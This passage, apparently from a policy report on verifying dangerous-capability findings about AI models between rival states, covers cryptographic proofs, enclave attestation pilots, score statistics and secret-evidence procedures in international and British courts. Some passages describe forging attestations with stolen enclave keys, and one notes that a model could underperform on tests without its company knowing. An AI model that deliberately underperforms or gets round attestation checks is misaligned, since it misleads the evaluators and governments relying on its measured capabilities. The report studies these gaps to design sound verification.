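*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) tests such proofs on several small models. The largest language model had only 250,000 parameters (weights). Proving one token of its output (a word or part of a word) took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. Each token needed its own proof, so at that speed one machine would take almost nine years to prove 200 answers of 500 tokens each, though many machines could share the work.

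In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could generate a proof of one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The largest models today have more than a trillion parameters. If a test lets the model write and run code, the prover must also show that the code ran correctly, which South and colleagues describe as much harder.

South and colleagues also suggest letting a user challenge the developer, after the event, to prove that the committed model produces a particular answer to a particular prompt. This could help A if it had tested the model through the company's public service and had no weights to compare. But B's company would benefit from failing the challenge, so the finding body would have to treat a failure like a refusal to supply evidence. Even an honest company might fail, because a model's output is partly random.

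### Enclave attestation

An attestation is a signed statement that a given computation ran on given inputs and gave a given result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a secure enclave can produce one. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. The chip derives its signing key from the secret numbers. As the enclave's software loads, the chip hashes each layer and signs the hashes. The company and the testers compare these with the hashes of software they have inspected. If the hashes match, they send in the weights and the tasks in encrypted form. The enclave runs the program, releases the result and erases the rest.

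The company and the testers don't have to trust each other, but both must trust the enclave's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the machine's operator would have to collude to break the guarantee. That may satisfy two companies that use a commercial cloud. State B may find it less reassuring, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the leading enclaves, are all American. Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off, so a company hosting its own test could stop it before it produced a result. The finding body should therefore record every run when it starts.

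Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, so 200 answers of 500 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. A graphics chip without an enclave ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second, which would take about eight minutes and cost 12 cents. Most of the slowdown came from using a general-purpose processor, which produced only 2.04 tokens a second without the enclave.

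On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent in the enclave, and the uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on the graphics chip. The enclave score would have been 57.4 percent if the researchers had left out answers that their marking program could not read. With a trigger of 55 percent, the same run would have fallen below the trigger if P included unreadable answers and above it if P excluded them.

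### Pilots with government institutes

Some newer graphics chips support enclaves, and Nvidia reports that using one slows its H100 by less than 5 percent. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot on that chip with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The pilot ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The session lasted 28 minutes and 3 seconds, all but 71 seconds of it spent agreeing on what to run.

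In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind test of a proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. AVERI, an American research institute, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects that included biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenMined, whose software ran the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

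Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Google could not rebuild the model from public software components in time, so the testers could not inspect all the code that handled their prompts, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software either. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI's staff then marked the answers themselves, so an attestation could cover the run but not the score. A test of whether a model can help someone work with pathogens might also need human experts to mark it, in which case the finding body would have to trust the markers as well as the chip.

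The pilot shows that two organisations can each contribute real secrets to a shared test when they want to cooperate. Trask and colleagues report no scores or running times, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a larger model. In March 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

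### When the suspect owns the machine

An enclave on the premises of B's company would have to resist attacks by the company itself, which could open the server and work on it for as long as it liked. In 2025, academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat several leading enclaves with cheap equipment placed between the processor and its memory. One team recovered keys used to sign attestations. Scher and Thiergart had noted a year earlier that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks.

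Someone with a stolen signing key could sign an attestation for a test that never took place. B's company could use one to report a score of 20 percent for a model that would score 58 percent. A broken enclave would also leak secrets to its host, so the company could read A's tasks if it hosted the test, or A could copy the company's weights if A hosted it.

A high score from the company's own machine is strong evidence even if the enclave is weak, because the company has no reason to forge a score above the trigger, but a low score from that machine is poor evidence. If A controls the machine, the finding body should trust a low score more than a high one.

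The parties could run the test on enclaves from two manufacturers. A forger would then have to break both, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking either one would be enough to steal the secrets. A small data centre guarded by both sides would probably be better, and Baker and colleagues list this among the facilities that verification would need. The finding body could buy the chips itself and check that nobody opened the servers. Much of the trust would then depend on guards and locks, which both governments understand better than chip design.

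### A score of 116 out of 200

Suppose both sides accept the site and the hardware. The model solves 116 of 200 hidden tasks, or 58 percent, and the trigger is 50 percent. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95 percent interval for the model's success rate on the whole pool is roughly 51 to 65 percent. (The standard error is the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.) The lower end of the interval is just above the trigger.

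The finding body has to choose the pass mark, t, before the test. A pass mark of 100 matches the trigger exactly, but some weaker models would reach it by luck. The lowest score whose whole interval is above 50 percent is 114. The table shows how often models of different strengths would reach each mark.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of scoring at least 100 | Chance of scoring at least 114 |
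|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 53% | 3% |
| 58% | 99% | 64% |
| 65% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The stricter mark protects B from a finding based on luck, but about a third of the time it would miss a model with a true rate of 58 percent. Using four times as many tasks would halve the width of the interval and reduce the tradeoff between these two errors.

A tester could also run several test sets and report only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one leading developer had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If A ran 27 test sets on a model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent, the chance of at least one score of 116 or more would be about one in three. Schnabl and colleagues propose a public log of attested results, which would help if testers had to enter every run before it began.

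The attestation proves how many tasks the model solved, but not that the tasks measure the danger. If 30 of the 200 tasks accidentally contained their own answers and the model solved all 30, it would have solved only 86 of the 170 sound tasks, or 51 percent, with an interval from about 43 to 58 percent. The case for a finding would mostly disappear, even though every signature and hash would still be correct.

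Even sound tasks may poorly predict what happens outside the test, as a researcher at Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For example, a model that answers written questions about laboratory work may still be unable to help a novice complete that work.

### What else the proof leaves open

Four other things would remain unproved:

- The company may have a stronger model. South and colleagues' proofs show that a model with a certain score exists, not that it is the best one its owner has.
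- There may be other copies of the model. A proof about one run does nothing to help find them.
- The model may not have tried. The company could have trained it to underperform, or the model could do so without the company's knowledge. P might also give it poor instructions.
- The public may be using a different model. The company's servers could attest that they run the weights behind c, but even a small update would change the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure records of each change, which could show how far a new version has moved from the tested one.

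All four gaps matter much more when B's company wants to prove it has stayed below the trigger. One high score under a fair program is enough to show that B has crossed it, even if the company is hiding a stronger model. To show it has stayed below, the company would have to account for every model it has and every reasonable way of instructing, equipping or further training each one. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

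A high score can also mislead if P includes a search tool that finds the answers, or if A trained its copy of the model on dangerous material. The commitment would expose the extra training, because the weights would no longer match c. The finding body could check the tools by running a much weaker model through P. If that model also solved 58 percent of the tasks, the original score would be poor evidence against B.

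B's company could still make a low score more convincing by first fixing c, then letting the finding body's examiners write P and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Enclaves are awkward for such open-ended work because both sides have to approve the code before it runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre may suit this work better.

### Zero-knowledge tests of nuclear warheads

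Arms control researchers have faced a similar problem. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, but can't look inside because the design is secret. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a grid of detectors, whose readings would normally reveal the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a genuine warhead should let 300 neutrons reach a detector and the target is 1,000, the owner preloads 700. The inspector learns nothing about the design of a genuine warhead because every detector reads about 1,000, while a fake produces counts that visibly differ from the target.

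The owner could cheat by matching the preloaded counts to a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the object and which on a reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. Any set matched to the fake has at least a 50 percent chance of being placed behind the reference warhead, where it would reveal the cheating. After five rounds, the chance of cheating undetected would be at most about 3 percent. A team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the method on blocks of metal in 2016, but no arms treaty has used it.

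The warhead test shows that two objects match. The equivalent for AI is to compare two cryptographic commitments, which takes seconds. Neither comparison shows what the object can do. Inspectors can infer a warhead's purpose from the missile that carried the reference warhead, but someone still has to test the AI model to learn its capabilities.

The warhead detectors have an advantage over enclaves because they don't need electronics. The 2016 team used droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so neither side has to worry about a hidden circuit. An enclave depends on a chip with billions of transistors and on some secret low-level software. Baker and colleagues call for open chip designs and ways to check finished chips against them, but neither is ready for use against a determined state.

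Neither method can find what a state has not declared. Replacing a dismantled warhead requires plutonium or enriched uranium and somewhere to work on it, whereas B's company could copy its model onto other drives in a few hours. The copy would have the same cryptographic commitment as the original.

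## Secret state information in international courts and sanctions bodies

Cryptographic proofs can protect a model's weights, but they can't show where State A's intercepted report came from or what else that state has in its files. International judges faced a similar problem in the first dispute that the International Court of Justice decided. The Court, which is part of the UN, hears cases between states and can't search a government's archives.

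### Britain's naval orders

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing 44 people. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, and Albania replied that the British squadron's passage had violated its sovereignty. A report by one of the captains mentioned orders called XCU. The court's judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), records that the judges asked for the orders, Britain refused to produce them on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them.

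The Court decided that it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and had not opened fire, even after the explosions. The judges found by 14 votes to 2 that the passage was lawful.

Britain eventually released the orders. *The Corfu Channel Case* (Carty, 2004) uses government archives to reconstruct the argument over disclosing them. The stated purpose was to test Albania's reactions. The orders allowed for a bombardment of an hour or so, with aircraft in support, if Albania fired, and mentioned earlier aerial photographs of Albanian defences. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, thought Britain would probably lose its damages if it disclosed them. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, conceded in January 1949 that its security objections were not strong enough to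 keep the orders from the Court alone. The Foreign Office's legal adviser, Eric Beckett, noted that the truly secret passages were very small, and suggested enlarging the blanks if Britain handed over an edited copy. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, chose to withhold everything.

Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary, because the judges accepted that a voyage to test Albania's attitude could be lawful. But they never considered whether plans for a long bombardment would have changed the voyage's character. For decades, outsiders could not judge that question either. In 1981, a member of parliament was still asking about 101 withheld items on the case (Hansard, 1981).

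The judges could at least compare Britain's explanation with the behaviour of ships that many people had watched. A finding body would have less evidence if State B withheld its company's test results, since a model can have a dangerous ability that never appears in public.

The Court was more willing to infer facts against Albania. It reasoned that a state controls its own territory, so a victim often cannot get direct proof of what happened there and should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Britain's witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. The judges found this insufficient, partly because he had only heard the rest of his account from others. They relied more on a test in which experts took a boat without lights along the coast on a moonless night, and observers at one of Albania's lookout posts saw and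 heard it. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

Britain had collected some of its evidence by sweeping the channel for mines in November 1946, against Albania's clearly stated wishes. It argued that it had to secure the mines before someone removed them. The judges unanimously held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, and warned that only powerful states could use a right to collect evidence this way. They still relied on what the sweep had found. If A tested a stolen copy of B's model, a finding body could likewise condemn the theft and still consider the test results, though this would reward the kind of spying that B most fears.

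### Serbia's defence council minutes

In 1993 Bosnia accused what was then Yugoslavia of genocide. By the time the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007, the case was against Serbia. According to ASIL's *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, Serbia accepted that most of the events had happened but denied any intent to commit genocide or responsibility for the Bosnian Serb army's actions. The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army, might have provided evidence on both points, but Serbia had classified them as a military secret and Bosnia had only redacted copies.

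Bosnia asked the judges to demand the full text of the redacted documents, or else to reverse the burden of proof on whether Serbia was responsible for the killings. The International Court of Justice (2007) did neither. It observed that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions, and it drew none from the redactions.

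The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. They did not find that Serbia had committed it or been an accomplice, but they held that Serbia had failed in its duties to prevent the genocide and punish those responsible.

The Court's vice-president strongly disagreed. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (Al-Khasawneh, 2007) points out that the Court's statute lets it call for documents and requires it to take formal note of a refusal. The majority had instead noted Bosnia's suggestion. He thought the Court should have demanded the minutes and, if Serbia still refused, either shifted the burden of proof or allowed freer use of inference, as in the Corfu Channel case.

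The majority was right that Bosnia had a great deal of material. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) that the judges had said they already had enough to decide the case (*Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*). But a court can have enough evidence to decide a case while one side still lacks the document it needs to prove its claim. The judges also required "fully conclusive" proof because the charge was so serious, and under that standard a secret document hurts only the side that has to prove something.

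The Yugoslavia tribunal already had the unedited minutes, which Serbia had supplied on condition that they stay confidential. Two courts in the same city were considering related events with different versions of the same records. Nine months after the judgment, IWPR's *New Light Shed on Belgrade Role in Bosnian War* (2007) reported that extracts in a book published in Montenegro contained hints that the ruling might have been wrong. A few passages chosen by an ally of the former Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević are weak evidence about the whole record. But the Court could not answer the doubt because its members had not read the minutes.

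It is defensible for a finding body to decline to draw an inference when a state has a real secret and the other evidence is strong, but refusing even to look at the withheld material is much harder to defend. The body could let one or two trusted people read B's unedited records in a secure room to find out whether the blanks hid a test result or the position of a radar station.

### Confidential leads at the Yugoslavia tribunal

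Criminal courts can imprison people, so they have stronger reasons than the International Court of Justice to be strict, but they depend just as much on governments. Waters (2024), in *But You Must Not Pronounce the Names*, argues that without secrecy states would not cooperate with war crimes courts and witnesses would not testify. But he also describes a day in a 2011 trial at the International Criminal Court (ICC) when secrecy led the participants to move repeatedly between open and closed session, and later deletions left parts of the public record impossible to follow.

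Rule 70 of the Yugoslavia tribunal gave governments a formal version of originator control. If a state gave prosecutors information in confidence, solely to help them find new evidence, they could not reveal it or its origin without the state's consent. For example, prosecutors could use a satellite photograph to find a mass grave, then present at trial what investigators dug up there.

If the state agreed to let prosecutors use the information itself in court, the prosecutors first had to disclose it to the accused. Even then, judges could not order the state to produce further material it had given the prosecutors, or force a witness who presented the information to answer questions the witness declined to answer on grounds of confidentiality. The judges' main remedy was to exclude the evidence if it would make the trial unfair.

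Wesley Clark, a retired American general who had commanded NATO's forces, gave evidence against Milošević under this rule in December 2003. Two US government representatives sat in the courtroom, the judges limited the subjects Milošević could question Clark about, and the tribunal delayed releasing the testimony so that the US government could ask for deletions. Clark testified that he had once asked Milošević how he could have let General Ratko Mladić kill so many people at Srebrenica, and that Milošević had replied that he had warned Mladić not to do it.

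Al-Khasawneh quoted that conversation in his dissent as evidence that Belgrade knew what was coming. Testimony given under American restrictions thus became public evidence in another court. Milošević at least heard Clark's accusation and could challenge him on it, though he could not question him about everything Clark knew. State A might accept similar terms for the analyst who handled its intercept if they protected her from questions about how A collected it.

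### How the Lubanga trial stopped

The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, has a comparable provision. Article 54(3)(e) lets the prosecutor promise not to disclose material obtained in confidence and solely to generate new evidence. In the court's first trial, such promises conflicted with Article 67(2), which Waters quotes. That article requires the prosecutor to give the defence anything that tends to show innocence or casts doubt on the prosecution's evidence.

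Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, faced charges of recruiting and using child soldiers. Prosecutors had collected a large share of their documents under confidentiality agreements, although the court's treaty allowed such agreements only for finding leads to new evidence. More than 200 of these documents might have helped the defence, and most had come from the UN, which had peacekeepers in the Congo. The UN and other suppliers would not let the defence see them. The judges could not see them either, so they could not tell how much withholding them mattered.

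On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to open, the judges stayed (suspended) the case. They said a fair trial had become impossible, and in July they ordered Lubanga's release. He remained in custody while prosecutors appealed. During the summer the UN offered the judges limited access to its documents, but the judges found the conditions too restrictive.

In October the appeals judges upheld the stay but reversed the order for his release. They accepted that the court had to respect a promise of confidentiality and could not simply publish the documents, but they held that the prosecutor should not have made promises that stopped the judges from checking whether the trial was fair. If a supplier refused to allow disclosure, the trial judges had to see the material themselves and decide what would make up for withholding it.

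The suppliers then agreed to give the judges full access to the documents. The judges examined them, along with the prosecution's proposals to disclose some in full and replace others with edited versions, summaries or similar evidence from other sources. They lifted the stay on 18 November 2008, and the trial opened in January 2009. In 2012 the court convicted Lubanga and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

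The trial judges stayed the case a second time in July 2010, after prosecutors refused an order to tell the defence the name of an intermediary who had helped them find witnesses. The prosecutors said he was not yet safe. The appeals judges lifted the stay three months later. They agreed that the prosecutor had to obey the order, but thought the trial judges should have tried lesser penalties before stopping the case.

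The hidden documents in a case like Lubanga's can change how much the visible ones prove. Suppose A has intercepted ten separate messages from B's company. Each has a 50 percent chance of looking incriminating if the model has crossed the trigger and a 10 percent chance if it has not. If A picks one message at random and it looks incriminating, the probability that the model has crossed the trigger rises from 10 percent to 36 percent. But if A reads all ten and shows only the worst, it will have an incriminating message to show 65 percent of the time even when the model is under the trigger. The same message then raises the probability to only about 15 percent. The finding body therefore needs to know about the other nine messages, even if B is never told about them.

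### Rule 118 at the Lebanon tribunal

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which opened in 2009 to try those accused of assassinating the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, wrote its rules with the recent Lubanga dispute in mind. Under Rule 118, prosecutors could not disclose confidential information that affected the security of a state or an international organisation without the consent of whoever supplied it, but they had to take reasonable steps to obtain that consent.

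If the supplier refused to allow disclosure and the information might help the accused, prosecutors had to ask a judge to approve measures to compensate. They could look for similar information elsewhere, provide a summary, set out the relevant facts, or change or drop a charge. Because the judge might have to rule without seeing the secret material, a companion rule allowed a special counsel to examine it, with the supplier's consent, and advise the judge. This role is related to that of a special advocate.

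This arrangement set out in advance what each party would do after a refusal, which the ICC had worked out only after stopping a trial. But it gave the judge weaker access than the ICC's appeals judges had required, and a supplier could still deny access to everyone. In that case, dropping a charge would be the safest remedy for the accused.

The tribunal also barred convictions based solely or decisively on an anonymous witness. Its convictions over Hariri's death relied mainly on patterns in mobile phone records, which the defence could examine and dispute. Secret information may have helped investigators decide where to look, but the judges could explain their reasoning using evidence that both sides had seen.

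### The end of the UN's North Korea panel

A sanctions panel is a small group of experts that investigates violations for the UN Security Council. It cannot compel witnesses or search premises, so it writes to governments and companies, studies shipping data and satellite images, visits countries that let it in, and uses any intelligence that states volunteer. A panel usually recommends action and leaves the decision to a committee of the Council's members.

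Under standards that a Council working group set out in 2006, panels should rely on authentic documents and their own observations where possible. Otherwise, they should seek several independent sources and prefer first-hand witnesses. They should let people they accuse reply where appropriate. To protect a source, a report may cite only "a Member State" or a confidential source, and the panel may keep the evidence in UN archives or a confidential annex. These standards are sensible, but when a report cites "a Member State" twice, readers cannot tell whether the information came from one government or two.

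The Council created its North Korea panel in 2009. The panel eventually had eight experts, one each from the five permanent members, Japan, South Korea and one other country. This gave it a range of views, but also brought the Council's disputes into its work. In 2018 the United States blocked publication of a report, claiming that Russia had pressed the experts to remove material about Russian violations.

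A dispute in 2018 closely resembled the situation an AI agreement would create. The Council had limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year, and countries had to stop supplying it once it reached the limit. In July, the United States told the sanctions committee that smuggling had already taken imports past that figure. It had counted tanker visits to North Korean ports but did not know how full the ships were, so it calculated totals for different loads. It said North Korea would have exceeded the cap even if the tankers had been only a third full. Russia and China asked for more details and held up the decision, which any member could do because the committee worked by consensus.

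The request for details was reasonable, since the United States was asking other countries to stop lawful sales based on its estimate. But there was no deadline, and no neutral examiner to decide when the United States had answered enough questions. A government could therefore block a finding indefinitely without showing that the evidence was wrong.

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have renewed the UN panel of experts on North Korea sanctions for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China abstained. Russia said the panel had become a channel for biased Western information, and it wanted the Council to review the sanctions regularly. Russia also had a direct interest in the outcome, because the panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was sending weapons to Russia. Days before the mandate ended on 30 April, according to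 press reports, experts from the panel told the Council's sanctions committee that missile debris they had examined in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv was North Korean. The sanctions and the committee remained in place, but without a UN team to investigate violations.

In October 2024, eleven countries announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, in October 2025, covered North Korean cybercrime and overseas computer workers. The team uses both intelligence from its members and public information.

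The new team can publish without Russia's permission, and its members can share secrets more easily because they trust one another. But Russia and China, the two countries whose cooperation matters most to the sanctions, do not take part. The team also has no authority to bind other states. If an AI finding body collapsed in the same way, A and its allies could keep monitoring B, but B would have little reason to accept their findings. An agreement should therefore not give the body a mandate that expires unless every major power agrees to renew it.

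### Conditions for using A's intercept

A could offer its intercepted report only as a lead. The finding body would then ask B's company for the test log that the report mentions, and would base any finding on the log. Asking for one test on one date could expose A's source, so the body could hide its interest by asking for a whole year of logs, or by asking several companies for logs from the same period. These broader requests would put some burden on honest companies, so the body should ask for no more than it needs to.

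The intercept would need stricter treatment if the finding relied on it. The body can test whether closed material is decisive by asking whether it would make the same finding without it. If the open evidence puts the probability that B's model has crossed the trigger at 85 percent, an intercept with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises it to 97 percent. If the open evidence supports only 30 percent, the same intercept raises it to 72 percent, making a doubtful claim probable. In that second case, B would need to know enough of the intercept's contents to answer it. The body should set aside all the closed material together, because if it tested three secret reports one at a time, each could look dispensable even though the finding depended on at least one of them.

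A and the body have to settle A's right to refuse disclosure before the body accepts the report. They should agree in writing on who may read it, whether B may learn that it exists, and what happens if A later objects to a summary. An ally that supplied part of the report would have to accept the same terms. A should also have to declare any related material that weighs against the report, and let a reader acceptable to both A and the body check its files. Without such a check, the body would be in the same position as the Lubanga judges, who knew that helpful documents existed but could not see them.

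If A then refused to let B have the minimum it needed to reply, the body should decide without the intercept. It should not hold the refusal against B, which has no control over A's secrets. The agreement could, however, state in advance that the body may draw conclusions from B's own refusals after a private inspection has failed. The people who negotiate with A should not decide the case, because they could not easily ignore a damning report they had already read if A withdrew it.

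## Closed hearings and special advocates

Even if State A lets the finding body rely on its intercepted report, State B still needs a way to answer a document it can't read. British courts handle this problem by hearing part of a case without one of the parties. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads the closed material and argues for the excluded party, but usually can't discuss the material with that party.

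Parliament created the role of special advocate in 1997 for deportation cases that rested on intelligence. Closed hearings have since spread to cases about terrorism curfews, frozen assets, employment, parole and security vetting. In *Al Rawi and others (Respondents) v The Security Service and others (Appellants)* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend them further on its own authority. The case concerned men who accused the security services of complicity in their mistreatment at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere. The government wanted a closed procedure because it had perhaps 250,000 relevant documents. Under the usual rule, public interest immunity, a judge can exclude a sensitive document from the case, so that neither side can use it. The government said it might have to consider whether to seek this exclusion for 140,000 documents, which could take three years.

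The court held that judges had no power to order a closed procedure in an ordinary damages claim, and that Parliament would have to decide whether to allow one. Parliament allowed one in the Justice and Security Act 2013. An AI agreement should likewise authorise closed hearings in its text, so that the finding body doesn't have to invent a procedure during a dispute.

### From application to judgment

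The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out how a case under the 2013 act proceeds. Someone, usually the government, first asks a court to declare that the parties may use closed material. The judge must be satisfied that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that the declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The government doesn't have to show the judge all of its secret material at this stage.

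The attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. Officials first run a "taint check" to find out whether the lawyer knows secrets from earlier cases and might accidentally reveal them. The advocate can then talk freely with the client and the client's ordinary lawyers until the closed material arrives. After that, the client can still send messages, but the advocate needs the court's permission to reply with anything more than an acknowledgement. The government sees each proposed reply and can object to it. If there are two advocates, one can delay reading the material and keep talking to the client in the meantime.

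The advocate next lists the passages that the client should see. The two sides negotiate over deletions and gists (summaries that leave out the sensitive details), and the judge rules on anything they can't agree on. The judge must let the government withhold anything whose disclosure would damage national security, unless the right to a fair trial requires disclosure. If the judge rules against the government and it still refuses to disclose something, the judge can stop it from relying on that material. If the material would have helped the client, the judge can order the government to drop or concede a point. The government told Ouseley that it had never refused in this way.

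At the hearing, the client and the ordinary lawyers leave whenever the court turns to closed material. The special advocate can cross-examine witnesses and call other witnesses. The judge then writes an open judgment for everyone and, where necessary, a closed one that only the government and the advocate receive. The security services check the open judgment for secrets before its release, and the advocate can argue that parts of the closed judgment should be in the open one.

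### The 2022 review

In the act's first five years, to June 2018, there were 54 applications for a declaration, according to Ouseley. England and Wales had 35, Northern Ireland had 19 and Scotland had none. Sixteen of the damages claims in England and Wales concerned British actions abroad, and eleven other cases were about passports or travel documents. Judges granted most of the applications and never revoked a declaration. No damages claim reached a full trial, and nearly all were settled.

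Ouseley concluded that the act was working as Parliament intended and had let courts decide cases they could not otherwise have tried fairly. The excluded party sometimes benefited, as when campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal with the help of closed material that the older rule would probably have left out.

Ouseley's terms of reference did not let him consider whether Parliament should have created the procedure. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, told him that the procedure was inherently unfair. He took the government's high success rate as a sign that it applied only in suitable cases. The rate is weak evidence of that, because the act's test is easy to meet and the government chooses which material the judge sees first. The special advocates wanted the government to supply a representative selection, but Ouseley thought this was unnecessary because the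 later argument over disclosure would show whether the procedure was still needed. A finding body should be stricter, since State A could mislead it by showing only its most incriminating intercepts.

### How much the excluded party must know

In *A and others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It said special advocates could usefully help detainees only if the detainees knew enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions. If the government alleged that a man had attended a particular training camp between certain dates, he could offer an alibi without knowing who had seen him there. But the government had told one detainee only that large sums had passed through his bank account, and had withheld the evidence linking the money to terrorism.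 The court found that Britain had violated the rights of four of the men, including him.

Britain's highest court applied this four months later in *AF (No. 3)*, a case about control orders, which could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day. The judges held that the person must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, however strong the closed evidence is. They rejected the government's argument that a hearing could be fair without disclosure if the secret case was so strong that no answer could make a difference. The government can keep the sources and much of the detail secret, but it can't rely on closed evidence to a decisive degree if it has disclosed only general assertions.

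One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, thought the European court was wrong and that its decision might destroy the control order system, but felt bound to follow it. The home secretary later revoked AF's order because the government was unwilling to disclose what the rule required. The rule therefore does some harm to security, and a finding body that adopted it would sometimes have to drop a strong case.

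Courts do not apply the rule in every case. Ouseley notes that they have commonly required less disclosure when the excluded person brought the claim, as happens in most cases under the 2013 act. An order to stop training a model is closer to a control order, because the finding body would impose a serious restriction on someone who did not bring the case.

Three other rulings each settle a further point:

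- *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007) held that a judge who reads the secret file alone is not an adequate substitute for someone who argues the excluded person's side.
- In *ZZ* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person whom a member state refuses to admit must always learn the essence of the grounds, even if the state may keep the evidence secret.
- *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), a European Court of Human Rights case about two students expelled on secret evidence, held that the less a state tells people, the stronger its other safeguards must be.

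### The advocates' complaints

Special advocates complain mainly that they have to work without instructions from the client. They can ask permission to send the client a question, but the request reveals their thinking to the government. They told Ouseley that replies to routine requests were slow. When they tried to send advice about a case's prospects, the government was more likely to object if the advice was optimistic, so a client who knew this might take a blocked message as good news. The government complained that some advocates were using requests to get closed material disclosed.

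The special advocates also said that their power to call witnesses was largely illusory. They had called experts in only one case under the act. Ouseley saw no reason for advocates to instruct experts on open evidence, since the client's ordinary lawyers could do that. But experts instructed by those lawyers can't examine the closed evidence, where the advocate most needs help.

The advocates' third complaint was that disclosure came too late. They said the government tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocates to propose which parts to disclose. By the time a client saw those parts, the advocate could no longer discuss the case freely. The government blamed delays on the advocates' repeated requests for searches and messages. Ouseley did not decide who was right, but recommended clearer guidance for both sides.

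Ouseley did find substance in the special advocates' complaints about poor support, especially in Northern Ireland. Ministers had promised a database where advocates could search closed judgments, but it was never properly established. When he visited a library of closed judgments at the main London courts, no advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it.

In *Closed material procedure* (2024), the UK government accepted most of Ouseley's 20 recommendations. It promised the database, an office in Belfast, more training and rules for confidential messages between advocates and clients. It refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, saying that the talks dealt with open matters and that a slip could reveal secrets. Ouseley had thought their absence could be unfair, because government negotiators know how strong the closed case is and the claimant's lawyers do not. B would be at the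 same disadvantage as the claimant if it negotiated a partial halt with A.

In April 2024, a month before the response, 25 special advocates told the attorney general that they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects, according to the Law Gazette. McCullough (2024), a leading special advocate, called the response underwhelming in *Washed-up* and pointed out that it came nearly six years after the review was due to begin. These complaints matter to a finding body because the procedure depends on lawyers willing to do the job. If they refused, closed hearings could continue only without the main safeguard for the excluded party.

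### The UN Ombudsperson

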